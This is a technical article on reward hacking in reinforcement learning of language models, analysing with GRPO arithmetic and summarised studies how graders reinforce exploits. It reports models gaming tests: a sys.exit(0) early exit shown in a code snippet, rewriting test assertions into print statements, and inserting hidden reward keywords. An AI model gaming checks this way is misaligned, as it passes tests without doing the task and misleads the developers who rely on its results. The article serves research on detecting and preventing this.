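# Deterministic grading and the reinforcement of exploits in reinforcement learning

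## What it means for a grader to be deterministic

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces outputs, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it mostly to improve a model at mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results. The grader may be a program that runs tests, a program that compares an answer with a key, or a second model that judges quality. Any of these can contain a flaw, and training then also raises the probability of outputs that score well only because of the flaw. Researchers call this reward hacking. One argument is that reward hacking is worse when the grader is deterministic, because a deterministic grader always gives the same output the same score and so rewards the same exploit every time.

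### The training loop

A training step starts with a prompt, such as a programming problem. The model being trained, called the policy, defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. Sampling from it several times produces a group of different attempts, called rollouts. The grader gives each rollout a numerical reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then changes the policy's weights to make some rollouts more probable and others less, and the next step samples from the changed policy.

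How far to raise or lower each rollout is the business of the algorithm. Many current systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped that network and took the average reward of the group as the expectation. Each rollout i with reward r_i then receives an advantage:

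A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

A rollout becomes more probable if it scored better than its group, which gives it a positive advantage, and less probable if it scored worse. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a success count for more when successes are rare in the group. If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect. When the grader scores only the finished output, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so the useless parts of a successful rollout gain probability along with the useful ones.

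In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe one variant of GRPO that omits the division and another that discards groups with uniform rewards. They also point out that the theory behind GRPO holds for any pass-or-fail reward, so the algorithm amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including wrong outputs.

### A program that exits early

Take a task that asks for a Python function which adds up a list. The grader appends its tests to the submitted program, runs the whole as one process, and reads the exit code, a number that the process returns when it ends. By convention zero means success. A failed test assertion makes Python stop with a non-zero code, so the grader counts zero as a pass. The following submission also returns zero:

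```python
import sys
sys.exit(0)                     # the submitted "solution"

assert total([1, 2, 3]) == 6    # the grader's tests, never reached
assert total([]) == 0
```

The call to `sys.exit` ends the process before Python reaches the first assertion, so no assertion fails. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes a near-identical call the same way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists early exit with a success status among the known ways of gaming a coding reward, along with deleting the tests and writing special cases for their inputs.

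Researchers have also built the flaw into training environments on purpose. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, left the flaw in a set of competition programming problems, following earlier work at Anthropic on its production environments. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used 103 coding problems and made the tests incorrect, so that a correct program would fail but one that exited early would still pass.

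The early exit produces an exit code of zero whether the task is to add up a list or to find the shortest route through a graph, regardless of what else the program contains or how many attempts came before. The reward rate of an exploit is the probability that the grader rewards an output that uses it. For the early exit under this grader, the reward rate is 1.

Suppose seven of the eight rollouts in a group attempt a hard problem and fail, while the eighth exits early and receives a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the early exit receives an advantage of about +2.65 and each failed attempt about −0.38. If one of the seven had solved the problem, the solution and the early exit would both have received +1.73, because the advantage is calculated from the rewards alone and both would have a reward of 1.

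The case against deterministic graders builds on this arithmetic. Once the policy has produced an exploit, a fixed test suite rewards it every time, so every rollout that uses it counts in its favour, while honest attempts that fail in the same groups lose probability. A noisy, ensembled or retrained reward model (a grader learned from human or machine preferences, which returns a score) rewards the same exploit only some of the time. When the exploit scores below the group average, the update reverses part of its earlier gain in probability. The exploit should therefore spread slowly or not at all under the inconsistent grader, but under the fixed one it should spread until it displaces honest work, and then persist. If this is right, it reverses a common view of the two kinds of grader. Gupta and Joshi note that the field has widely assumed that rewards computed from answer keys and unit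 tests are difficult to game.

### Four properties under one word

"Deterministic" in this argument covers four properties: repeatability, generality, constancy and visibility. A grader can have some without the others, and each affects training differently.

In computing, "deterministic" ordinarily means repeatable, so a deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same output to the same prompt. Test suites are repeatable, except for tests whose results depend on timing or the state of the machine. But a reward model with frozen weights is repeatable too, apart from small rounding differences in the hardware, so repeatability can't explain the contrast between fixed tests and an inconsistent reward model. If a frozen reward model rewards a trick only some of the time, the trick must score well on some prompts or in some wordings and badly in others. Otherwise, a reward model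 becomes inconsistent only if someone retrains it during the run. Strict repeatability may matter little anyway, since a policy seldom produces the same long output twice.

Generality means that the same trick earns reward on every prompt and in every phrasing, and it depends on both the grader and the exploit. Under a single test suite, the early exit passes on every problem, while a program that hard-codes the expected outputs passes only on the problem those outputs came from. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov write that earlier experiments generally offered one to three hacks that worked 100 percent of the time regardless of the problem, while their own environments called for more than a handful of distinct strategies. A flaw in an answer checker can be perfectly repeatable but narrow. Gupta and Joshi's survey cites a checker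 that accepts answers off by one, but only when the correct answer is 10,000 or larger. Learned graders can also have broad flaws, such as the survey's example of language-model judges that approve a response consisting only of a colon.

Constancy means that the grader stays the same throughout training. Developers break it when they patch a test harness mid-run or retrain a reward model on a schedule. *DeepSeekMath* tried such a schedule because an old reward model may not be good enough to supervise a policy that has since changed. Its iterative version of GRPO retrains the reward model on data built from the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10 percent of historical data, and then resumes training the policy against the updated model. Between updates, the reward model is as fixed and repeatable as any other.

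A grader that stays the same can still have a changing error rate, because the outputs it grades change. Gupta and Joshi report an example from outside reinforcement learning, in which a verifier without reference answers rejected 68 percent of the wrong outputs from a weak generator but only 17 percent of those from a stronger one.

Visibility means that information about the grading reaches the policy. It may come from the prompt, as in one of Golechha and colleagues' settings, where the system prompt described the available exploits, or from test files that the policy can open. It may also come from the rewards alone, which is harder to prevent. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) wrote deliberately flawed verifiers and ran a search that could submit candidate outputs and observe the reward but could not see the code. Within two queries, the search found an exploit in 94 of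 100 trials against the mathematics verifier and in 98 of 100 against a verifier of software tool calls. Within four queries, it succeeded in every trial. The candidates came from a fixed pool of templates, so these query counts do not carry over to a language model that has to devise the exploit itself. Still, Yudelson and Ivanov's models found the early exit during training without any hints. Hiding the tests does not prevent this exploit, because the program ends before any of them runs.

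The table compares six kinds of grader on the four properties. Temperature, which appears in the fourth row, controls how random a model's text generation is. At temperatures above zero, the same judge can give different verdicts on the same output.

| Grader | Repeatability: same output, same verdict | Generality: same trick pays on every prompt and in every phrasing | Constancy: grader unchanged during training | Visibility: policy can see or infer the grading |
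|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes, apart from flaky tests | Depends on the exploit: yes for early exit, no for hard-coded outputs | Yes, unless developers patch it | Often in part, through example tests or readable files; otherwise from rewards |
| Answer checker | Yes | Depends on the flaw; many apply only to certain answers or formats | Yes | The rule is easy to guess, the answer key usually hidden |
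| Frozen reward model | Yes | Often no; varies with prompt and wording | Yes | From scores only |
| Judge sampled at non-zero temperature | No | Varies; some short strings pass widely | Yes, if model and instructions stay the same | From verdicts, or from instructions if the policy has them |
| Ensemble | Yes, if all members are frozen and all are counted | Only if the trick scores well with enough members | Yes, if the members are frozen | From combined scores |
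| Periodically retrained reward model | Yes between updates | Often no, as for a frozen one | No | From scores, though old inferences may stop holding |

Only the sampled judge is unrepeatable by design. An ensemble of frozen reward models is itself a frozen function, so it is repeatable too. It can reduce generality, because a trick has to score well with several members at once. This helps to the extent that the members err independently. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

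### Random error, systematic error and entrenchment

The rate at which a grader rewards a trick is an average over prompts, wordings and any chance in the grader itself, so the same rate can describe different situations. A judge that accepts the trick at random half the time has a rate of 0.5. So does a repeatable reward model that always accepts the trick on half of the prompts and never on the rest. A policy that learns to distinguish the two halves can use the trick only where the reward model accepts it, raising the rate among its actual uses towards 1, but no policy can do this with the random judge, whose decisions don't depend on the prompt.

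*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls a grading error random when its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic when it depends on a property of the prompt or the output, such as a format or a keyword. For example, a grader that accepts every wrong output with probability 0.2 makes random errors. An early exit then has the same chance of being accepted as any other wrong program, so the policy gains nothing by switching to it, and random errors mostly just slow training. The grader's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs it accepts, stays fixed under random error but can rise or fall under systematic error as the policy learns to trigger or avoid the error.

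The flaws of real verifiers are mostly systematic. Ray describes false positives as structured regions, where each bug lets through a recognisable family of wrong outputs. Errors in a deployed test suite persist on particular tasks, so *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) treats them separately from random corruption. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) emphasises that the settings of answer checkers matter a great deal. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi summarise, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same set of answers, all of which were mathematically identical to the correct one.

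A grader's error can be systematic without being consistent. For example, a judge might accept 60 percent of wrong programs that exit early and 5 percent of other wrong programs. Each verdict is uncertain, but the error is systematic because its probability depends on what the program does. Adding randomness to a flawed grader makes its error random only if the grader becomes equally likely to accept the exploit and other wrong outputs.

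An exploit is entrenched when it makes up most of the policy's outputs and continues to do so under further training, including training with a corrected grader. In Jose and Stastny's runs where the policy learned to hack, it was exploiting the tests in about 100 percent of rollouts by the end, but showing that the exploit was entrenched would require more training with the flaw repaired. Even an exploit that the grader rewards every time may not persist. Golechha and colleagues mention a run in which a 32-billion-parameter model learned to hack and later stopped.

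The experiment in Egashira and colleagues that comes closest to testing persistence alternates two graders. The flawed grader accepted wrong outputs that had a particular property, which in some runs was a chosen keyword. A correct grader replaced it once every ten steps or once every two. In most cases the triggering behaviour survived, and the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning. But the correct grader checked only the final answer, so including the keyword did not reduce the reward for a correct answer. A repaired test harness would fail an early exit every time, so the survival of a harmless keyword is weaker evidence of entrenchment than the survival of an early exit would be.

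## How the training update reinforces an exploit that pays

GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same prompt, so whether an exploit spreads depends on how often it is rewarded compared with honest attempts. An exploit that is rewarded 60 percent of the time becomes more likely on a problem that honest attempts seldom solve and less likely on one that they usually solve. The early exit is rewarded every time, so honest attempts cannot outscore it on any problem.

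### Comparing the pay rate with the mean reward

Let q be the pay rate, p the share of rollouts that use the exploit, and s the honest pass rate, meaning the share of the other rollouts that earn a reward. If every reward is 0 or 1, the mean reward is

m = p·q + (1 − p)·s

In the GRPO variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, the exploit's average advantage over many large groups is

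q − m = (1 − p)(q − s)

The factor 1 − p is positive as long as some rollouts are honest, so the sign depends on q − s. The exploit gains probability while it is rewarded more often than honest work, and loses probability once honest work is rewarded more often. An exploit that is rewarded 60 percent of the time stops gaining probability when honest attempts pass at the same rate. Honest work can overtake any exploit except one that is always rewarded, which it can at most tie with because s can't exceed 1.

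The usual form of GRPO complicates this by dividing by the standard deviation, which depends on the same rewards. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect for rewards with two levels. The expected advantage is still q − m, multiplied by a positive factor that depends only on the group size and the mean reward, so its sign stays the same. For groups of eight, their formula gives a factor of about 1.9 when half of all rollouts earn a reward, rising towards 2.65 when almost none or almost all do.

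The paper is about training on the sum of two rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. If no output can earn both and each is worth the same, the sum acts like a flawed pass-or-fail grader that gives the same reward to a correct output and to an exploit, which in this example is a short but incorrect output.

### Groups of eight

A single group differs slightly from this average. If K of eight rollouts earn a reward, each of those K gets an advantage of √((8 − K)/K) and each of the others gets −√(K/(8 − K)). The table shows one exploit in four different groups. The last three columns weight the two possible outcomes by how often the exploit earns a reward.

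| The other seven rollouts | Advantage if the exploit pays | Advantage if it does not | Expected, q = 1 | Expected, q = 0.8 | Expected, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 failures | +2.65 | 0 (no update) | +2.65 | +2.12 | +1.32 |
| 4 honest successes, 3 failures | +0.77 | −1.00 | +0.77 | +0.42 | −0.11 |
| 6 honest successes, 1 failure | +0.38 | −1.73 | +0.38 | −0.04 | −0.68 |
| 7 honest successes | 0 (no update) | −2.65 | 0 | −0.53 | −1.32 |

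Some derivations, including the one in *SPPO* (2026), use the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. In a group of eight, this shrinks every advantage by about 6 percent without changing its sign, so 2.65 becomes 2.47.

The first row shows that on problems the policy cannot solve honestly, an inconsistent grader can slow the reinforcement of an exploit but cannot reverse it. When no honest attempt succeeds and the exploit goes unrewarded, the whole group scores zero and produces no update. When the exploit is rewarded, the update strongly reinforces it. This holds however rarely the grader rewards the exploit, because the exploit is penalized only if an honest attempt in the same group succeeds.

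Real batches contain prompts of all four kinds. Suppose an exploit that the grader rewards half the time appears equally often in groups like the first row and groups like the third. It gains 1.32 in the first kind of group and loses 0.68 in the other, which is a net gain even though honest attempts almost always succeed on half of the prompts. A small number of unsolvable problems can keep such an exploit growing, and a policy that can distinguish those problems from the rest can use the exploit only on them.

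Making an exploit's reward smaller has a very different effect from making it rarer. If a grader gives an exploit 0.1 every time, and everything else in the group earns 0, the exploit's advantage is +2.65 every time, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the reward. If the grader instead gives it a reward of 1 in a tenth of cases, the exploit gets that advantage only in those cases. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a reward for correct answers plus a bonus for negative ones. Lowering the bonus's weight to as little as 0.1 delayed the exploit's takeover but did not prevent it. The same weight did prevent it in a 4-billion-parameter model, so partial credit can help, but it is an unreliable substitute for rewarding the exploit less often.

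### Exploits that always pay

If honest attempts sometimes fail and the exploit never does, q exceeds s throughout. Li and colleagues model this case with a policy that chooses between a useless action, an exploit that always gets the reward, and an honest action that succeeds with some probability below 1. They prove that the exploit comes to dominate from any starting point, under an idealised update that averages out sampling luck.

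An exploit's takeover can be hard to anticipate. In one calculation, the policy's outputs were initially 50 percent useless, 5 percent exploits and 45 percent honest attempts, which earned a reward 91 percent of the time. The share of honest attempts grew first because they were common and scored well above the mean. As the useless outputs disappeared, the mean reward rose nearly to the level of honest attempts, and the exploit, which scored slightly higher than they did, began to gain share. It reached 99 percent of outputs after 10,235 steps.

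The result changes if honest work never fails. Both strategies then earn the same reward, and the one that is more probable at the start displaces the other. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among different correct ways of solving a problem: under GRPO, the most common one displaces the rest. Which case applies to a language model depends on what it can learn to repeat. On a single repeated prompt, the policy can learn a particular correct answer, which earns reward as reliably as any exploit. Across thousands of different problems, the honest strategy is to try to solve each one, and it fails on some of them, while the early exit uses the same two lines on every problem.

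These models also give each action its own adjustable score, whereas in a language model the same weights produce every output, so raising the probability of one output alters others. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, allow for this in an analysis of a fixed verifier that accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. They track the share of accepted outputs that are wrong and find two influences on it. First, wrong outputs contribute to the update in proportion to their existing share, which always favours further growth. Second, what the policy learns from correct outputs also affects the exploit. If the change that separates correct outputs from rejected ones also favours the exploit over correct outputs, the exploit gains from that learning too. If the change favours correct outputs over the exploit strongly enough, the exploit's share falls, even though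 the verifier always accepts it. So an exploit is not mathematically certain to take over in a real network, although the reward itself never pushes its share down.

Total reward rises whether or not the accepted outputs are correct, so the reward curve doesn't show which is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of prompts, outputs and verdicts also looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires an outside check of correctness.

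When Li and colleagues trained language models on such rewards, the exploit came to dominate the models' outputs. In a programming experiment, they added a reward for any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in their problem set could do. By the end of training, 98 percent of the 1.7-billion-parameter model's programs and 91 percent of the 4-billion-parameter model's exited immediately. In four attempts, the smaller model solved none of the held-out problems, compared with 33 percent after training on the tests alone, and the larger model solved 11 percent, compared with 59 percent. Immediate exits were already common at the start of training, at 64 percent of the smaller model's programs and 30 percent of the larger model's. But training also reinforced an exploit that was initially rare. When negative answers earned a bonus, both models went from giving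 them less than 1 percent of the time before training to nearly always after it.

### When honest reward is scarce

How often an exploit earns reward can change even if the grader doesn't, because the policy may carry out the exploit badly at first. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two models of 3 to 4 billion parameters write access to the test function for a set of programming problems, without suggesting that they use it. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many rollouts, but they kept real assertions that their own solutions failed, so the exploit rarely earned reward. Within about ten steps, the models largely stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems.

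The problems were of medium and high difficulty, and honest attempts seldom passed. After about 25 steps the models went back to rewriting the tests, now replacing the assertions with print statements that could not fail. This version reliably earned reward and soon dominated. The same sequence appeared in both models with each of five random seeds. It is consistent with the comparison of q with s, since the policy dropped the exploit while it earned less reward than honest attempts and adopted it once it earned more.

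Wu and Tang then gave the models easier problems. One model kept solving them honestly and never returned to the exploit. The other solved fewer of them and did return. Wu and Tang also capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update, at values from 50 down to 10. In both models, the exploit took over sooner when the cap was lower. The cap limits what the policy learns from honest successes without changing the exploit's reward, so the result is good evidence that this learning holds an exploit back. However, both models were small, and few developers would give a model write access to its own tests.

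### How fast the exploit spreads

The simplest model of speed comes from evolutionary biology. In the replicator equation, a type grows in proportion to its current share and to the gap between its fitness and the population's average. With reward as fitness, the exploit's share changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(q − m) = p(1 − p)(q − s)

The log-odds of the exploit, ln(p/(1 − p)), grow at the constant rate q − s if the honest pass rate s stays the same. They rise by 6.9 as the exploit goes from 0.1 percent of outputs to 50 percent. If s is 0.2, this takes 6.9/0.8 ≈ 8.6 units of time when the exploit always passes (q = 1) and 6.9/0.3 ≈ 23 units, about 2.7 times as long, when it passes half the time (q = 0.5).

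The delay matters more when honest work is improving. If the honest pass rate rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.9 over 30 units of time, the exploit that is always rewarded still reaches half of all outputs after about 10 units. The exploit that is rewarded half the time grows only until the honest pass rate reaches 0.5. It peaks at about 0.7 percent of outputs, then declines to about 0.02 percent, below its starting share. This calculation assumes that honest skill improves no matter how far the exploit has spread. That is optimistic, because a policy that mostly cheats gets little practice at solving problems.

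When an output is rare, its probability grows more slowly under GRPO than under the replicator equation. According to Rad and colleagues, the plain replicator form describes GRPO only if each step also penalises distance from the current policy. Without that penalty, the equation has an extra factor. In a model with a separate score for each action, the average update to an action's score is proportional to the action's own probability, because the algorithm can learn only from outputs it has sampled. For an exploit competing with honest work, the log-odds then grow in proportion to p(1 − p)(q − s). The ratio of 2.7 barely changes, but about nine-tenths of the time the exploit takes to rise from 0.1 to 50 percent now passes before it reaches 1 percent, compared with a third under the replicator equation. An exploit may therefore spend most of a run at a frequency too low for anyone to notice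 and then spread quickly.

Luck matters a lot in the early phase. With 128 rollouts per step, a policy that uses the exploit 0.1 percent of the time samples it in only about one step in eight. In the other steps the exploit cannot become more likely, and it may become slightly less likely. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski et al., 2026) derives the probability that a group contains both rewarded and unrewarded rollouts, so that the policy learns from it, but misses some rare rewarded output. For an exploit used 0.1 percent of the time, in groups of eight with half of the rollouts earning reward, this probability is 98 percent. Such updates tend to move probability towards the rewarded outputs that were sampled and away from those that were not. This protects the policy while the exploit is rare, but once the exploit is common, honest solutions become the rare rewarded outputs and tend to lose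 probability.

### Saturation

Once an exploit that always earns the reward has spread, groups with uniform rewards become common, and the rewards in these groups don't update the policy. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only the KL penalty, if the developer uses one, still acts in such a group. This term penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training.

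When a policy has almost completely adopted the early exit, a group of eight rollouts may contain seven that use it and one that tries to solve the problem. If the attempt succeeds, all eight earn a reward and the policy doesn't change. If it fails, the attempt receives an advantage of −2.65 and each early exit receives +0.38. Training can therefore reduce the probability of honest attempts in this situation, but never increase it. As honest attempts disappear, these updates stop too, and the policy keeps using the early exit.

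If a grader rewards an exploit only some of the time, training still gets a signal when the policy always uses that exploit, because some groups of rollouts have mixed rewards. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability of mixed rewards in a group of N rollouts as 1 − m^N − (1 − m)^N, where m is the probability that a rollout is rewarded. When the exploit is rewarded 80 percent of the time, 83 percent of groups of eight are mixed, compared with none when it is always rewarded. In a group made up entirely of exploits, the positive and negative advantages cancel out, so the exploit's share of rollouts doesn't change. But an honest success that appears among seven such exploits receives an average advantage of +0.42, compared with zero if the exploits were always rewarded.

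An honest failure in the same kind of group receives −1.69 on average. Averaged over successes and failures, honest work gains only if more than 80 percent of honest attempts pass, which is the same comparison of s with q as before. An unreliable exploit therefore doesn't correct itself. The policy can recover only if it still attempts the task occasionally and passes more often that way than with the exploit. If the exploit's success rate falls after saturation, honest attempts can more easily outperform it, but recovery still depends on how many of them remain. Mixed groups can also strengthen the exploit, because training on them reinforces the wordings of it that the grader accepts.

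Replacing uniform groups with newly sampled ones, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes for a variant called DAPO, supplies groups with mixed rewards, but it cannot make an honest success worth more than an exploit that always earns the reward. The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour, which can limit an exploit's share of responses but does not remove the incentive to use it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that under repeated GRPO updates with this penalty, the probability of earning a reward settles above that of the reference model. Success here means whatever the grader accepts, so the result covers accepted exploits as well as correct answers.

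### A hidden keyword that always earns reward

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how an exploit spread when every use of it was rewarded. The study was small, and the company published it in May together with an offer of free credits on its training platform. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, for 100 steps on short writing tasks. Part of the reward depended on the visible task, and the rest depended on whether the text contained a particular word that the prompt never mentioned.

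In one set of runs, the model had to write a story about an ancient forest, with no other constraints, and each run rewarded a different word. The table shows how often the model used the rewarded word before training and how many training steps it took for half of its stories to include it.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
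| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Prime Intellect concludes that an exploit takes longer to emerge when it is rare, but that no frequency is low enough to be safe. The results support this down to about one story in 600, but they don't cover exploits that a model produces once in a million attempts. The lowest frequencies match one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples, so the true rates could easily differ by a factor of two or more.

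The measured delays fall between the predictions of the two models of speed. "Midnight" was five times as common as "copper" at the start. The replicator equation predicts that "copper" would take about 1.4 times as long as "midnight", and the slower form of GRPO predicts about 4.6 times as long. It took 2.5 times as long. A language model with shared weights need not match either prediction closely, and Prime Intellect reports one figure per word, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

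In a separate experiment with the word "silver", the researchers tracked the within-group variance of the keyword reward. It stayed near zero while the word was rare, climbed steeply as the word spread to half of the outputs over roughly 20 steps, and fell back to zero once nearly every output contained it. In every run where the exploit took hold, the variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, defined as the point where the word passed 50 percent of outputs for good. This timing is expected, because the variance of any yes-or-no reward is greatest when about half of the outputs earn it. The same arithmetic explains the later fall, since rewards barely vary once nearly every output earns them.

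The difficulty of the visible task also changed how quickly the exploit spread. When the model had to satisfy all nine constraints to earn any visible reward, it almost never did, and "silver" reached half of the outputs in 38 steps. When the task was so easy that the model earned full visible reward from the start, reaching half took 47 or 51 steps, depending on the version. It took 58 steps when the visible reward was the average over all the constraints and 77 when it was the average over seven of them. In both of these cases, the model had room to improve its visible reward and did so. Adding a rule against the letter "v", which "silver" breaks, encouraged the exploit because it made the visible reward harder to raise.

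Prime Intellect explains the pattern as competition for a limited amount of learning signal. Dividing by the standard deviation would produce such competition. If a keyword is worth 0.1 and nothing else varies in a group of eight, a single output with the keyword gets an advantage of +2.65. If visible rewards in the group also vary, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the keyword adds only about 0.29 to the output's advantage on average.

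This experiment added the keyword reward to the visible one, so an output could earn both. With a test suite that accepts either a correct program or an early exit, the exit has no advantage on easy tasks once honest attempts nearly always pass, whereas the keyword still earned its bonus on top of a perfect score. The fast takeover on easy tasks therefore depends on adding the two rewards. The fast takeover on tasks that are too hard should also occur with a pass-or-fail grader, because one exploit among seven failures receives the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

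## What random grading errors do to training

An exploit spreads when it earns reward more often than honest work does, and random grading errors change both rates. A grader that makes such errors sometimes rejects the early exit, which may give some protection that a fixed test suite lacks, but it also rejects some correct programs and accepts some ordinary failures.

### Youden's index

Rad and colleagues describe a pass-or-fail grader by two numbers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the same share for wrong outputs. Statisticians call the difference Youden's index:

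J = TPR − FPR

A perfect grader has J = 1. A grader that accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong outputs more often than right ones has a negative J.

Let b be the share of wrong outputs that the policy produces for a prompt. With one correct and one wrong way of answering, GRPO changes b on average at the rate

db/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [b(1 − b)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Every factor except J is positive, so J alone determines the direction. Wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if J is negative. At J = 0 there is no systematic change. The equation also requires b to lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a policy that never produces a correct output gives the update nothing to reinforce.

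When J is positive, noise slows learning but leads to the same end point, which Rad and colleagues summarise as "rate, not fate". They estimate that training takes about twice as long at J = 0.5. That estimate is roughly correct for the middle of training but too low near the end. If the grader flips a quarter of its verdicts at random, J is 0.5. Integrating the equation for this case shows that the noisy run takes 2.4 times as long as a clean one to reduce wrong outputs from 90 to 10 percent, and 4.9 times as long to reduce them from 50 to 1 percent. In the clean run, σ shrinks as mistakes become rare, and dividing by it keeps the updates large. Noise keeps σ high, so the noisy run loses this benefit.

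To test the boundary at J = 0, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 Python problems. They checked each program with tests and then corrupted the verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

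| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The model improved at every positive J, barely changed at zero and lost almost all of its ability at −0.1. These results support the prediction about direction, but they don't test the prediction about the end point because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The collapse at −0.1 may have a second cause. The training software gave zero reward to outputs over the length limit, and Rad and colleagues suggest that this lowered the effective J as the outputs deteriorated.

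At J = 0.3, the model trained with a grader that only makes false rejections scores 1.4 points higher than the one trained with a grader that only makes false acceptances. The equation may explain the difference. When 87 percent of outputs are wrong, σ is about 0.19 with the first grader and 0.44 with the second, so the first model should learn more than twice as fast early on.

### Why equal noise leaves an exploit in place

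Youden's index (J) averages over all wrong outputs, so it can hide a rare exploit, which is a wrong output with an unusually high chance of reward. Suppose a test suite accepts 95 percent of correct programs, every wrong program that exits early, and no other wrong programs. If early exits make up 1 percent of the wrong programs, J is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94. As the policy shifts from ordinary failures to early exits, the false-positive rate rises towards 1 and J falls towards −0.05. Rad and colleagues note that the two rates can drift during training, and that the equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A high J at the start of training therefore doesn't guarantee that J will stay high if the grader has an exploitable flaw.

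Adding random errors to a grader that passes early exits does not fix it. Suppose the grader flips each verdict with probability d, regardless of the output. A correct program and an early exit, which would both normally pass, each earn a reward with probability 1 − d, while an ordinary failure earns one with probability d. With d = 0.2, the early exit and the correct program are each rewarded 80% of the time and the ordinary failure 20% of the time, so the early exit is still rewarded as often as a correct solution and more often than a failed attempt.

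The same holds for the comparison between the pay rate q and the honest pass rate s. After the flips, these become d + (1 − 2d)q and d + (1 − 2d)s, and the difference between them is

(1 − 2d)(q − s)

For d below one half, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign, so an exploit that always passed the original tests still earns reward more often than honest attempts that sometimes fail. Honest work could overtake an exploit that was rewarded 80 percent of the time if correct solutions were still rewarded every time. Equal noise prevents this because it also reduces the reward rate for correct solutions to 80 percent.

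Using different error rates for passes and fails doesn't help either. If an original pass leads to a reward with probability u and an original fail with probability v, the difference is (u − v)(q − s). Randomising the verdict alone can't separate an exploit from a correct solution, because both start with the same verdict. The grader's errors can disadvantage the exploit only if they depend on something else that distinguishes the two.

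In a group with one early exit and seven failures, the early exit's advantage is +2.65 without noise. If the grader flips each verdict independently with probability 0.2, the early exit's average advantage falls to about +1.26, which is still the highest in the group. In a group with seven early exits and one correct solution, the noisy grader rewards each rollout with probability 0.8, so the correct solution's average advantage is zero, as it is without noise.

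Random grading errors slow the spread of an exploit. Under the replicator equation, if a fifth of honest attempts succeed, the early exit takes 8.6 units of time to rise from 0.1 to 50 percent of outputs with accurate grading, and 14.4 units when a fifth of verdicts are flipped. But the errors also slow honest learning, so the policy may be no better at solving problems by the time the exploit becomes common.

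### How much noise training tolerates

Experiments with deliberately flipped rewards show that a model can still learn to solve problems when many of its rewards are wrong. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with Proximal Policy Optimization and no KL penalty. They flipped rewards by question, so each flip reversed the grades of all four rollouts for that question. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model started at about 5 percent. Its best score was 75.85 percent with correct rewards and 72.02 percent with 40 percent of questions flipped, which corresponds to J = 0.2. Training collapsed when 50 percent of questions were flipped, where J is zero.

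Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 30 percent of questions, although J was still 0.4 and the equation predicts only slower learning. They attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since the model also learned poorly from correct rewards. The algorithm may also have contributed. A weak model often gets every rollout for a question wrong. If the grader marks them all correct, GRPO makes no update, but Proximal Policy Optimization can reinforce them all because it uses a learned estimate of the expected reward.

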